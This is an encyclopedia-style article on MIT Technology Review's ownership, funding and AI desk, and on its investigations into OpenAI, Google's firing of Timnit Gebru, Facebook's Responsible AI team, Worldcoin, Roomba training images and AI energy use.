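# MIT Technology Review's reporting on AI labs, safety and ethics

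## The magazine, its owner and its AI reporters

MIT Technology Review is an American magazine about new technology and its effects on business, politics and daily life. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a research university in Cambridge, Massachusetts, owns it. Its staff publish every weekday online and six times a year in print. The reporters and editors on its artificial intelligence (AI) desk have worked inside OpenAI's offices, investigated Facebook's algorithms, and followed the argument over whether AI could end humanity.

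Much of their work concerns AI labs, the organisations that develop advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI says it aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at most tasks. Many of the researchers in the articles work in AI ethics, which deals with the harms AI does to people now, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploitation. Others work on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, and they tend to worry more about systems that do not exist yet.

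### From alumni journal to newsstand

An association of MIT class secretaries published the first issue in 1899, under the name The Technology Review. For most of the following century it was an alumni magazine with a small public readership. By 1996 it had lost $1.6 million over seven years and was close to shutting down. R. Bruce Journey became its first full-time publisher, the entire editorial staff lost their jobs, and in April 1998 a new team relaunched it as Technology Review, aimed at executives, financiers, researchers and policymakers. Circulation rose from 92,000 to 315,000 by 2003, including 95,000 free copies sent to alumni.

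Steven Marcus, the editor who had lost his post, described the new stance as "cheerleading for innovation". Some of that outlook remained in 2005, when Jason Pontin, then editor and publisher, wrote in Technology Review's *A Letter to MIT Alumni* that the magazine championed MIT's "vital interests", meaning new technology and new science. In the same letter, he announced that the magazine would halve its print schedule, move money to the website and stop covering how companies finance new technologies, so that its writers could concentrate on the technologies' impact.

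When it later introduced a redesign of its print edition, MIT Technology Review announced that explaining technology was no longer enough, and that its journalists should help the people who make and use technology make better decisions. It promised more articles on ethics and policy. A version of that mission opens *Our mission*, a staff page from about late 2020, when several of the reporters in the cases below worked for the magazine.

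The magazine's readers are still largely the people Journey's team targeted. MIT Technology Review's media kit, which its sales staff show to advertisers, gives an average print circulation of 193,000 and includes every living MIT graduate in the audience. About two-thirds of those who attend the magazine's events are directors or more senior executives. These people decide what technology their employers buy, so companies selling AI want to reach them.

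### What MIT's ownership means

The most exact account of the magazine's ownership dates from September 2019, after news broke of links between the MIT Media Lab, a research laboratory at the university, and Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender. The lab's director, Joichi Ito, resigned. He had also been on the magazine's board since March 2015, and left it on 7 September.

Three days later MIT Technology Review published a statement about its relationship with MIT. The magazine is a non-profit company with charitable status under US tax law. MIT wholly owns the magazine, which claims editorial independence from the university. In 2019 most of its directors, including the chair, were senior officers of MIT. The directors oversaw its finances and governance and advised the chief executive and senior staff on strategy. Besides its business earnings, the company received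 what it called investment support from MIT's general budget.

MIT Technology Review's *Board of Directors*, a list from after Ito's departure, names seven directors. Four were MIT's provost, its vice president for finance, the dean of its business school and the chief executive of its alumni association. Two others were a retired MIT physicist and a member of the MIT Corporation, the university's governing body. The seventh, a media lawyer, was the only one without an MIT position. The provost, Martin Schmidt, chaired the board in 2020. He was also in charge of MIT's dealings with industry, and the offices for corporate relations and technology licensing reported to him.

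This arrangement shields the newsroom from some pressures. The magazine has no outside shareholders, such as technology companies or investors, who might gain from a gentler article about OpenAI. MIT's money also makes it less likely that a few angry advertisers could endanger the magazine. Pressure could still come from MIT itself, or from any company or donor whose goodwill the university wants, which could in principle come to include a lab like OpenAI.

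Ito's seat is the clearest example of the problem. For four and a half years, he helped govern the company that employed the reporters while heading a laboratory they might have needed to investigate. The magazine and the Media Lab also had a barter deal. The magazine held many of its large conferences on the sixth floor of the lab's building and, in return, let a small number of the lab's corporate members attend free or at a discount.

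The magazine said in its statement that it took no money from the lab, Ito or Ito's investment funds, and so received none of what Epstein gave to the lab. This covers only gifts to the lab. MIT's general budget did support the magazine, and the statement does not discuss that budget's many sources. It also does not explain how editors handled stories about the Media Lab while the lab's director was on the board. Nothing in the statement suggests that Ito interfered with an article, but readers have to take the newsroom's independence in those years on trust.

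The current rules are firmer about what journalists owe the university. MIT Technology Review's *Editorial guidelines* tell staff not to favour people or technologies because of a connection with MIT, and state that promoting the university is not their job, which is quite different from the position in Pontin's letter. The guidelines now describe "several" directors as senior MIT officers, where the 2019 statement had "most". They also describe the staff as employees of MIT. The university could change the board whenever it liked, so the promise of independence depends on MIT's restraint and on editors willing to insist on it.

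### Who else pays

The rest of the income comes from subscriptions, advertising, sponsored content and events. Sponsored articles can appear alongside the journalism on the home page, in newsletters and in the print magazine. MIT Technology Review's policy requires each one to carry a clear label and the sponsor's name. Either the sponsor or the magazine's advertising team produces the article, and editorial staff are not involved. The publisher, Elizabeth Bramson, who is also the company's chief executive, approves the subject.

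MIT Technology Review's media kit offers clients of its custom-content studio, MIT Technology Review Insights, a place "alongside trusted journalism" and a chance to come across as credible voices on emerging technology. Labels keep attentive readers from mistaking the advertisements for reporting, but sponsors are paying partly for the reputation of the reporting nearby.

The editorial guidelines let sponsors see the design of a package of articles they are funding, but not the articles themselves. They also let the business side consider whether the broad topic of a special issue will attract advertisers. This leaves more room to influence the choice of special-issue topics than the content of any one article. Reporters cannot accept free trips from companies they cover, but editors traveling to meet a potential advertiser may let the advertiser pay for the trip.

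AI companies are among the magazine's advertisers and sponsors. The January/February 2026 issue, MIT Technology Review's *10 Breakthrough Technologies* (2026), carried an advertisement for Infosys Topaz, a set of generative AI services for businesses. The clearest evidence is the sponsorship of EmTech, the magazine's conference series. MIT Technology Review's *EmTech AI, the longest-running AI business conference, kicks off today* (2025) lists the consultancies KPMG and Deloitte and the software companies AutogenAI and EDB as sponsors of its May 2025 AI conference. MIT Technology Review (2025) also announced Adobe as the presenting partner for its general technology conference that November.

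The lead sponsors of EmTech AI in April 2026 were the computer maker HPE, the software engineering company Ascendion and GC Cybersecurity, according to MIT Technology Review (2026). Box, Samsung Next and the chipmaker Micron were also partners. The investment company Vanguard was the lead sponsor of MIT Technology Review's EmTech Future (2026) in the autumn. Most of these companies sell AI products, advice or hardware to other businesses. None of the four announcements lists OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind as a sponsor.

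The labs do supply speakers. OpenAI sent its head of engineering for ChatGPT in April 2026, and the autumn programme featured a vice president of research at Google DeepMind. Anthropic's deputy general counsel is listed on MIT Technology Review's *Speakers* page for 2025. Because the editorial team chooses the programme, journalists who report on a lab may also want its executives to speak, which could matter more than sponsorship money. This doesn't mean that they write more favourably about the labs that take part.

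Sponsors are also among the speakers. MIT Technology Review's *Speakers* page for 2026 lists executives from all three lead partners, along with the magazine's own editors and the OpenAI engineer. The guidelines require organisers to describe sponsors' speeches at events as purchased. The page gives only each speaker's job title and employer, so readers cannot tell from it which appearances, if any, a sponsor paid for.

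### The reporters and editors

The people in the table recur throughout the magazine's AI coverage.

| Name | Role at the magazine |
|---|---|
| Gideon Lichfield | Editor in chief, November 2017 to 2021 |
| Mat Honan | Editor in chief since August 2021 |
| Niall Firth | News editor in 2020; executive editor for the newsroom in 2026 |
| Will Douglas Heaven | Senior editor for AI, in post by late 2020 and still there in 2026 |
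| Karen Hao | Covered OpenAI from 2019; senior AI reporter in 2020, later senior editor for AI |
| Eileen Guo | Senior reporter on technology policy, ethics and social issues in 2020; on features and investigations in 2026 |
| Melissa Heikkilä | Senior reporter on AI in 2024; no longer on the masthead in January 2026 |
| James O'Donnell | Senior reporter on AI and hardware in 2026 |
| Grace Huckins | Reporter on AI in 2026 |

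Hao, who wrote the OpenAI profile and the Facebook investigation, has a degree in mechanical engineering from MIT and once worked at a startup that came out of Google X, Google's laboratory for experimental projects. Her staff page, MIT Technology Review's *Karen Hao*, lists ethics and social impact as her particular subjects. She later moved to The Wall Street Journal and wrote a book about OpenAI. According to the publisher's page for the book, Penguin Random House's *Empire of AI*, she thought of the company as "the good guys" when she began covering it.

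MIT Technology Review's *Will Douglas Heaven* lists his doctorate in computer science from Imperial College London and his time as chief technology editor of New Scientist. Heikkilä previously covered AI policy for POLITICO in London and Brussels, according to *Melissa Heikkilä*, a conference biography from Slush. James O'Donnell writes on his website that he has recently focused on AI in policing, war and surveillance. Guo led the reporting on Worldcoin, a project that scanned people's eyes in exchange for cryptocurrency.

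On the January 2026 masthead, only Heaven, O'Donnell and Huckins had AI in their job titles, although Guo and the China reporter, Caiwei Chen, also work on subjects that involve it. They belong to a wider team under the science editor, Mary Beth Griggs, who is in charge of AI, biotechnology and climate change, according to her biography, MIT Technology Review's *Mary Beth Griggs*. Honan was still editor in chief in October, when a new print editor who had joined in the spring introduced herself to readers, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Introduces New Print Editor* (2026).

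Under the guidelines, a reporter should send the subject of a controversial story a "no surprises" letter before publication, listing every allegation and finding of fact. The subject can reply, but does not see the article or approve quotations. Journalists may not own shares in companies they cover. An outside fact-checker checks every feature and investigation. The magazine has reason to check carefully, since in 2005 Pontin said that only three of ten stories by one freelance writer had been entirely accurate.

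### Newsletters, events and prizes

Investigations and long features take up the most reporting time. The AI desk also sends a newsletter, The Algorithm, each Monday. Hao once wrote it, and O'Donnell had taken over by 2025. In its entry for that year's Online Journalism Awards, MIT Technology Review (2025) reported that on average 44% of recipients open it. The Download, a daily digest of technology news, goes to nearly 250,000 people. Jennifer Strong, the senior editor for podcasts in 2020, hosted In Machines We Trust, an audio series about how automated decisions are spreading into everyday life.

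The magazine's journalists conduct live interviews at EmTech, and some of these make news. At the 2023 event, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, explained his fears about the technology. The magazine's best-known regular feature is probably its annual list of 10 Breakthrough Technologies, the ones the newsroom thinks are likely to change the world most. The editors choose them for their importance and do not mean inclusion as praise. The 2023 list, for example, included cheap military drones. In his letter introducing the 2026 list, Honan described the magazine's approach as "curious skepticism", with occasional room for awe.

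The AI desk's work has been shortlisted for major prizes more often than it has won them. The 2025 investigation of AI's electricity use by O'Donnell and the climate reporter Casey Crownhart was a finalist for a 2026 National Magazine Award in reporting (MIT Technology Review, 2026), but The Atavist won (American Society of Magazine Editors [ASME], 2026). The wider energy project, *Power Hungry*, was a finalist for technology reporting at the Online Journalism Awards, and the magazine's newsletters were finalists there in 2025. Hao's individual prizes include ASME's NEXT award for journalists under 30 and an American Humanist Media Award.

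## Inside OpenAI, Google and Facebook, 2019–2021

Between February 2020 and March 2021, Karen Hao published stories about three companies that had promised to develop AI responsibly. OpenAI and Facebook gave her access to their staff. For the Google story, she worked from an unpublished research paper that one co-author had given her and an interview with another, who had just lost her job. The companies' actions are fairly well documented, but their reasons are harder to establish.

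### OpenAI and openness

OpenAI let Hao spend three days in its offices, starting on 7 August 2019. She interviewed nearly three dozen people, including current and former employees, collaborators and outside experts, and obtained leaked internal documents. Many of the insiders insisted on anonymity because they lacked permission to speak or feared retaliation.

Hao (2020), in *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI’s Bid to Save the World*, reported that OpenAI employees voted every year on when AGI would arrive, and that half of them bet on it arriving within 15 years. They treated the company's charter, a 2018 statement of principles, with near reverence. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) cited two of Hao's examples: the company tied employees' pay to how well they followed the charter, and Greg Brockman,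 the chief technology officer, recited it "like scripture".

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that promised to share its research, code and patents. In early 2019 it set up a for-profit arm, which capped investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and soon took $1 billion from Microsoft. It also held back the code of GPT-2, a language model, because it feared misuse, a decision critics thought overdramatic. By the time Hao visited, OpenAI was keeping some projects quiet, making employees sign non-disclosure agreements and forbidding them to talk to the press, according to *OpenAI Under Fire*, a summary of her profile published in the newsletter The Batch. Hao concluded that competition and the constant need for money had eroded the openness OpenAI still advertised, but she did not dismiss its humanitarian aims.

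Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left in 2018, responded by calling for more transparency and for regulation. He added that his confidence in the research director, Dario Amodei, "for safety is not high", as Inverse's *OpenAI’s idealism was no match for capitalism* reported. (Amodei later co-founded Anthropic.) But Rao Kambhampati, a past president of an association of AI researchers who had criticized OpenAI before, thought the profile had the tone of an attack without a revelation to justify it.

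Hao described the reaction inside OpenAI in her 2025 book, *Empire of AI*. Sam Altman, the chief executive, emailed staff about the article, and the company then refused to speak to Hao for three years.

This probably hurt Hao less than it would have hurt a reporter who depended on official interviews, since much of the profile came from former employees and leaked documents. It also left her with less of the company's side to report. Hao told Big Think that OpenAI did not respond when the book appeared, although Altman had alluded to it in a post just before publication.

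OpenAI's own correspondence, which the company began publishing in 2024 to defend itself against a lawsuit from Musk, provided a better test of the profile. The first batch (OpenAI, 2024) included an email that Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, sent Musk on 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI was founded. Sutskever expected that it would "make sense to start being less open" as the lab approached its goal. He took the company's name to mean that everyone should share in the benefits of AI once it was built, and thought the lab could keep the science to itself. Musk replied "Yup" the same day.

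Sutskever's reason was safety. He was discussing an essay about what might happen if AI suddenly became far more capable and a safe version were harder to build than an unsafe one. In that case, he argued, publishing everything would help anyone unscrupulous with enough hardware. The quotation in OpenAI's post stops before an aside in which Sutskever called sharing everything "definitely the right strategy" for the time being, for recruitment purposes. So openness was partly a way to compete with Google and others for researchers.

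The founders did not hide this view entirely. When a WIRED fact-checker asked in March 2016 whether OpenAI was giving away all its research, Brockman drafted a reply saying that doing so seemed best in the short term but might not be later. OpenAI also wrote in its charter, which was public before Hao's visit, that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing.

"Eroded" is therefore only partly accurate. OpenAI had always planned to become less open, but had told the public it would do so for safety. Withholding GPT-2 fits that explanation reasonably well. The ban on talking to journalists is harder to explain as a safety measure, and fits Hao's account of a company protecting its image and its lead.

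The emails also support what she wrote about money. OpenAI (2024) published a second batch in December 2024, which included Sutskever's updates to Musk from the summer of 2017. Researchers had recently learned to combine hundreds of processors in a single experiment, so a lab now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger to compete. Sutskever wanted to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible. The founders were soon negotiating over a for-profit company, and Musk left after the others refused to give him control. OpenAI had launched with a public commitment of $1 billion, but as a non-profit it raised less than $45 million from Musk and just over $90 million from everyone else, according to OpenAI.

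They fit less well with the idea that OpenAI began as a collaborative lab and later turned competitive. Before the launch, Brockman hoped OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group. But by February 2016 Musk was telling him that they would either get the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind", Google's AI lab. The rivalry existed from the first weeks, and Hao's profile makes the early years look less competitive than they were.

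OpenAI chose which emails to put in its posts and blacked out parts of them, so the published emails are not a neutral record. Musk is also an inconsistent source, since he demanded transparency in 2020 but had agreed to less of it in 2016. In May 2026 a jury rejected his $150 billion suit over the company's shift from its original mission (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict settled Musk's legal claims, but not whether Hao's description of the company in 2019 was accurate.

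### Google and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper

On 2 December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, announced on Twitter that the company had forced her out. She was known for research showing that facial recognition was less accurate for women and people of colour. The immediate dispute was over "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper she had written with colleagues about large language models, AI systems trained on huge amounts of text. Google had done much of the early research on such models, and one of them, BERT, by then underpinned its search engine.

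Almost nobody outside Google had seen the paper. Hao got a copy from Emily Bender, a co-author and linguist at the University of Washington, who asked her not to publish the draft itself. Two days after Gebru's announcement, Hao summarised the paper in MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020).

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" described four main risks. The first was that training large models takes a lot of electricity and money, so the benefits go mostly to wealthy organisations, while climate change hits poorer communities hardest. The second was that training text scraped from the internet contains racist and sexist language, under-represents countries with less internet access, and lags behind movements such as Black Lives Matter that try to change how people speak. The datasets were also too large to document or audit properly.

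Their third concern was misdirected research. They argued that language models manipulate words without understanding them, and that companies keep funding them because they make money, which leaves less for systems that might understand language or learn from smaller, carefully chosen datasets. This is the most speculative of the four concerns, since it depends on what counts as understanding and on how well the neglected research would have turned out. Their last concern was that people could assume fluent text is meaningful. Someone could use a model to produce election misinformation, and a model's errors could cause unintended harm. In 2017, Facebook's translation software turned a Palestinian man's "good morning" into "attack them", and he was arrested.

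Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, explained the company's objection in an email to staff, which Platformer printed in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Dean wrote that the paper "ignored too much relevant research". He said it discussed the environmental impact of large models but disregarded later work that had made them much more efficient, and raised the problem of bias without considering recent attempts to reduce it. He also said that the authors had given reviewers one day's notice when the company required two weeks, and had submitted the paper without waiting for a response.

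Hao had the draft, so she could check part of Dean's complaint. The draft had 128 references and mentioned several efforts to make models smaller and cheaper and to measure their bias, although it treated these efforts as inadequate. Dean could fairly say that it gave the newer work too little weight, but "ignored" was an exaggeration. Readers could not see the draft, so they had to trust Hao's summary.

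MIT Technology Review also quoted Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, who said the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. His experience suggests the objection was unusual, though it may not be typical of reviews at Google.

Gebru and Dean may have been describing different things when they discussed timing. In an email that Platformer also printed, Gebru told colleagues that she had warned the public relations and policy staff before writing the paper and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. Dean was referring to the formal review, and Gebru could have missed that deadline even after consulting widely. Neither account explains why Google wanted the paper withdrawn rather than revised.

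Google and Gebru also disagreed about how she left. Dean said Gebru had demanded the names of everyone consulted about the paper and their exact feedback, and had said she would otherwise leave and work towards an end date. Google accepted this as a resignation. Gebru said she had asked to negotiate a last day after her holiday, and that the company cut off her email before she came back. Google also reportedly objected to a message in which she told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because nothing changed. In both accounts, Gebru raised the possibility of leaving and Google made her departure immediate.

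Hao interviewed Gebru on 14 December, and MIT Technology Review (2020) published the conversation two days later. Gebru said that Megan Kacholia, a vice president, had ordered her, a week before Thanksgiving, to retract the paper. She spent the holiday writing a six-page response to what she could gather of the criticism. Kacholia replied by asking her to confirm that she had withdrawn the paper or removed the authors' names. Gebru also said that public relations and policy staff had watered down earlier research by her team.

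Google declined to comment on the interview, so some of this account comes only from Gebru. She acknowledged that she did not know who had initiated her dismissal or whether the paper was the whole reason for it. By 15 December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 others had signed a petition against what they called "unprecedented research censorship".

Gebru's conclusion was more moderate than the petition's language. She did not think that companies should stop employing ethics researchers, but she wanted legal protection for them, more funding from outside the industry, and government oversight, because a team without power could become a "fig leaf" for its employer, as her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, put it.

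Google ended its internal investigation in February 2021. It put Marian Croak, an experienced Black engineering executive, in charge of a new responsible AI organisation, and Dean set out a plan to clarify how the company approves papers for publication, NDTV reported. With this plan, Google acknowledged that the approval process had been unclear, which was close to Gebru's complaint in November. The company still maintained that she had resigned.

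### Facebook's Responsible AI team

In spring 2020 Ari Entin, Facebook's communications director for AI, asked Hao whether she would like a closer look at the company's work. She decided to write about Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had spread machine learning through Facebook's products and now led its Responsible AI team. Whenever she asked what the team was doing about misinformation and hate speech, he and Entin steered her towards AI bias, in which an algorithm systematically disadvantages a group of people.

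In *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation*, Hao (2021) traced this reluctance to how the company chose its algorithms. Quiñonero had built FBLearner Flow, a platform that let engineers with little knowledge of AI train and deploy a model within days. By mid-2016, more than a quarter of Facebook's engineers were using it and had trained over a million models.

Krishna Gade, who managed engineering for the news feed from 2016 to 2018, told Hao how the company tested these models. A team would train a model, for example to change the order of posts or to catch content that broke Facebook's rules. It then ran the model on a small share of users and measured the effect on engagement, including likes, comments and shares. If engagement fell too much, the team discarded the model. Otherwise it deployed the model and kept monitoring it. Every few days engineers received alerts that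 likes or comments were down, and they had to find the cause and decide whether to retrain a model.

This process could favor misinformation even if nobody involved wanted it to spread. If false or inflammatory posts attracted more reactions, models that promoted them would be more likely to pass the test than models that hid them. The strength of this effect depends on what Facebook meant by "too much", and Hao did not give a threshold.

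The company had evidence of the problem. In a 2016 presentation that The Wall Street Journal later obtained, Facebook researcher Monica Lee found that 64% of joins to extremist groups came from the company's recommendations. A task force set up in 2017 found that maximising engagement was correlated with political polarisation, and that reducing polarisation would reduce engagement. Its members described some of their proposals as "antigrowth", and Facebook did not adopt most of the proposals. Facebook disputed the Journal's reporting in a blog post, but Mark Zuckerberg himself published a chart in November 2018 showing that posts attracted more engagement the closer they came to breaking Facebook's rules.

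An anonymous AI researcher who had joined in 2018 made the strongest claim. He told Hao that his team had run "study after study" and found that models that maximise engagement increase polarisation by learning to show people increasingly extreme views on issues they care about. The team could measure users' opinions shifting over time. That is better evidence than a correlation at a single moment, but opinions also shift for other reasons, especially in the years around an election. Hao did not publish the studies or describe a comparison group of similar users who saw a different feed, so outsiders could not tell how much of the change the algorithms had caused.

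The same researcher said that his team had proposed showing less depressing material to people who seemed vulnerable. A spokesperson could not find documentation of the proposal. The researcher also dismissed Facebook's system for predicting suicides on live video as "more of a PR stunt". Facebook replied that the team had since identified people at risk and increased the number of welfare checks, but published no figures on how many alerts were real emergencies.

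Hao's second main claim was about the team that might have tackled these problems, which Quiñonero started in April 2018 with five people, under the name Society and AI Lab. An early idea was to find comments that expressed extreme views and hide them unless a reader chose to see them. Former employees said that such work got little money or support because it didn't help Facebook grow.

At the end of August, Donald Trump and other Republicans used the hashtag #StopTheBias to accuse the technology companies of suppressing conservatives. On 20 September Zuckerberg met Quiñonero for the first time since the team's creation and wanted to know how to remove bias from the models that moderate content. AI bias became the team's top priority, and the team gained staff and money.

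Hao saw this as a way to protect growth by calming conservative users and staying ahead of regulation. Facebook denied it, and a spokesperson said the company had built the team "because it was the right thing to do". The order of events supports Hao, as does her report that Mike Schroepfer, the chief technology officer, expected Congress to legislate against discriminatory algorithms. But Facebook's motive is still an inference, and the work was valuable regardless. Almost none of Facebook's thousands of models had been checked for bias, and a few months later the US housing department accused the company of illegally using race to decide who saw housing advertisements.

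Facebook also denied that it had neglected misinformation, saying that several teams handled it within their own parts of the platform. Hao reviewed the company's full list of these projects and found no team responsible for changing the recommendation systems to spread less misinformation. Schroepfer had told her earlier that the company created dedicated teams for problems that were important and poorly defined. By that standard, Facebook was treating bias as a more urgent problem than misinformation.

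The team's main product was Fairness Flow, a tool that lets engineers compare a model's accuracy for different groups. Under its guidelines, if conservatives post more misinformation, a fair detector should flag more conservative posts, and the same applies to liberals. But a former researcher said that staff under Joel Kaplan, the head of policy and Facebook's most senior Republican, insisted that detectors should not affect conservatives more than liberals. They once blocked a medical-misinformation model that had noticeably reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns. Changing it to meet their rule would have left it with "literally no impact on the actual problem", the researcher said.

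A spokesperson for Kaplan's team denied any pattern and said newspapers had mischaracterised individual cases, but would not discuss the retraining of misinformation models on the record. Hao later corrected a line that wrongly suggested Kaplan had used Fairness Flow himself. The correction did not affect the more serious allegation about his staff, although that allegation rests mainly on one anonymous source.

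Hao last spoke to Quiñonero a month after rioters stormed the US Capitol in January 2021. He told her that his team couldn't feasibly study every problem, and that people would spread lies and hatred with or without AI. When she asked whether the algorithms had really changed nothing, he said twice that he didn't know. The House of Representatives included the full article, with its corrections, in the documents for a hearing on 25 March, two weeks after publication.

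## The people, data and energy behind AI products

Hao's stories about OpenAI, Google and Facebook had relied on people who worked there. From 2022 the magazine's reporters spent more time with people whose data companies had collected, such as villagers whose eyes a start-up had scanned and volunteers whose homes a robot had photographed. They also tried to work out how much electricity AI uses, which its developers mostly did not disclose.

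### Worldcoin's test users

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-founded Worldcoin, which set out to give everyone in the world a share of a new cryptocurrency. To stop people from claiming twice, the company built the Orb, a metal sphere that photographs a person's irises and turns their pattern into a code. Worldcoin's founders also expected proof of being human to become valuable as AI got better at impersonating people online.

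Guo and Renaldi (2022), in *Deception, exploited workers, and cash handouts*, investigated Worldcoin's trial stage, when the company signed up about half a million people. They interviewed more than 35 people in six countries, including some who had worked for Worldcoin and some it had scanned or tried to recruit. Company representatives would turn up for a day or two to collect scans in villages across West Java, and at markets, campuses and metro stops in two dozen mostly developing countries. The representatives offered local currency, Worldcoin tokens, AirPods or the prospect of future wealth, and sometimes paid local officials, but said little about what the company wanted.

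Worldcoin first promised volunteers $20 worth of its currency, a tenth up front and the rest over two years, according to Protos' *People who donated their eyeballs to Worldcoin feel cheated*. It later offered 25 tokens, which had no public price and might have turned out worthless. Orb operators earned $3 per sign-up, apparently rising to $6 if they reached 500 a week, which gave them good reason to scan quickly and explain little. Many complained that they never received all their commission.

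In *Common Sensing*, the artist Hito Steyerl listed the main findings of MIT Technology Review's Worldcoin investigation as deceptive marketing, exploited workers, a failure to get informed consent, and the collection of more biometric data than Worldcoin acknowledged. The consent problem is the most serious of these because people cannot change their irises if the data is stolen.

Thirty-five interviews are too few to show how common these practices were among half a million people. BuzzFeed News investigated Worldcoin separately and saw internal documents suggesting that the trial's main value lay in the Orb, which could let the company dominate the business of proving that an online account belongs to a real person. Worldcoin said it would anonymise and delete the biometric data once it had perfected its systems, but it had not committed to a date and had already stored almost half a million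 scans.

Worldcoin went ahead with its official launch in July 2023, after signing up some 2 million people in the trial, according to The Conversation's *Worldcoin is scanning eyeballs to build a global ID and finance system*. Kenya's government suspended the scanning within days, and Spain's data protection authority ordered a temporary halt in March 2024. Both acted more than a year after Guo and Renaldi's story, when Worldcoin was much more visible, so it is hard to know whether the reporting influenced them.

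The magazine published its "AI Colonialism" series in the same month as the Worldcoin story. Hao and other reporters argued in the series that the AI industry was enriching a few people at the expense of poorer communities, much as colonial powers had. One article covered data labelling, the paid work of tagging images, text or sound so that models can learn from them. Labelling companies had found cheap, well-educated workers in Venezuela after its economy collapsed. Guo's next major investigation also involved workers in Venezuela.

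### Photographs from a Roomba

In 2020 a robot vacuum cleaner photographed a woman sitting on the toilet, and the picture ended up on Facebook. In *A Roomba recorded a woman on the toilet*, Guo (2022) worked out how it got there.

The robot was a development version of the Roomba J7, made by the American company iRobot. A vacuum cleaner that steers by camera has to recognise furniture, cables and pets, so iRobot collected pictures from real homes to train its software. It sent the pictures to Scale AI, a San Francisco start-up that hires contractors around the world to label data. Workers in Venezuela marked the objects in each picture, and some posted screenshots in private groups on Facebook and the chat app Discord where labellers talked about their work, according to PetaPixel's *Robot Vacuum Took Photo of Woman on Toilet That Was Shared on Facebook* (2022).

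Guo obtained 15 of these screenshots, one of which showed a child. iRobot confirmed that the pictures came from its robots, which makes the evidence for this chain unusually strong. There may well be other such chains, since labellers and academics who study their work told the magazine that sensitive images often reach labellers.

iRobot ended its contract with Scale AI shortly after the magazine asked about the pictures. But its chief executive, Colin Angle, defended the collection of images in a LinkedIn post. He wrote that the robots could not become smart without such data, and that it came from "paid data collectors and employees" who had signed consent agreements, never from customers. The company told Guo that it had also encouraged these people to remove anything sensitive, including children, from rooms where the robot was working. It would not show her the agreements, citing legal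 reasons.

Nearly a dozen testers then contacted MIT Technology Review, and several shared their agreements with iRobot. For *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023), Guo compared these documents with the company's defence. The main agreement, about 1,300 words long, let iRobot use images and video for "machine learning and object detection". The company also promised to vet outside suppliers and hold them to strict confidentiality. iRobot did not mention in any of the agreements testers shared that other people would look at the pictures.

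iRobot's spokesman, James Baussmann, replied that tests involving labelling had their own, more specific terms, and that the company could not be sure these testers had taken part in the work Guo had described. This is a reasonable objection as far as it goes. But iRobot did not dispute that the main agreement was genuine, and it could have settled the matter by publishing the specific terms.

The testers' complaints varied. Greg, a software engineer who had tested more than 50 products, had expected people to check only the images the software could not handle. Igor, who worked in IT for a bank, thought iRobot had explained the data collection responsibly but blamed the company for letting a contractor export the pictures. Another tester, B, had only skimmed the agreement because he wanted a free product. iRobot took the robot back and gave him a $30 gift card for three months of daily data.

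These people came forward because the first story had upset them, so they are unlikely to be typical of iRobot's testers. But the agreement's clause about foreign servers covered only participants outside the United States, and that gap does not depend on the testers' memories. Several Americans among them were surprised that their data had gone abroad. Albert Fox Cahn, a privacy campaigner, pointed out that a tester also had to consent for everyone else in the home.

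iRobot said that it had notified the people in the 15 pictures. It did not answer when the magazine asked whether it would tell the other testers, and those who had come forward had heard nothing. They had few legal options. Justin Brookman, a privacy specialist at Consumer Reports, told Guo that American companies face fairly low legal barriers to collecting people's data, and that regulators can step in mainly when a practice is deceptive or unfair, both of which the law defines narrowly.

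### Measuring AI's energy use

The magazine's best-known early story on energy, written by Hao in June 2019, reported that training a single AI model could emit as much carbon as five cars over their lifetimes. The estimate came from Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. They ran several language models for up to a day each and measured how much power the hardware drew. They multiplied this by the training times the models' developers had published, then converted the total into emissions using the average for US electricity.

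The five-car figure, about 626,000 pounds of carbon dioxide, was for an unusual case in which Google researchers used an automated search to test many designs for a language model and pick the best. Strubell and her colleagues estimated that training BERT, a more typical model, emitted about 1,400 pounds. A developer also needs to run such a search only once, and others can reuse the design. Hao's headline was therefore misleading even if the estimate was right.

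The estimate by Strubell's team turned out to be far too high. In 2021 David Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, calculated that the search had emitted 88 times less. Strubell's team had assumed standard graphics processors in an average data centre, but Google had used its own more efficient chips in one of its more efficient buildings, which accounted for a factor of about five. Strubell's team had also assumed that the search tested full-sized models, but it tested small versions of each design, which accounted for a factor of nearly 19.

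Outsiders could not easily have found these mistakes, because Google had the records. By then "Stochastic Parrots" had used the estimate in its warning about energy. Jeff Dean, who had criticised that paper for overlooking efficiency gains, was one of Patterson's co-authors.

Six years after Hao's story, *We did the math on AI's energy footprint* (O'Donnell and Crownhart, 2025) focused on the energy needed to answer users' requests. The reporters spoke to two dozen experts, read hundreds of pages of projections and questioned the main AI companies. Researchers measured the energy graphics processors used to run open models, which they can run on their own machines. For text and images, the reporters doubled this figure to allow for cooling, other computing and the rest of the data centre.

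| Request | Estimated energy in joules | In watt-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Text, Llama 3.1 8B (small model) | 114 | 0.03 |
| Text, Llama 3.1 405B (large model) | 6,706 | 1.9 |
| Image, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, standard quality | 2,282 | 0.6 |
| Image, same model, higher quality | 4,402 | 1.2 |
| Five-second video, 16 frames per second | 3.4 million | 944 |

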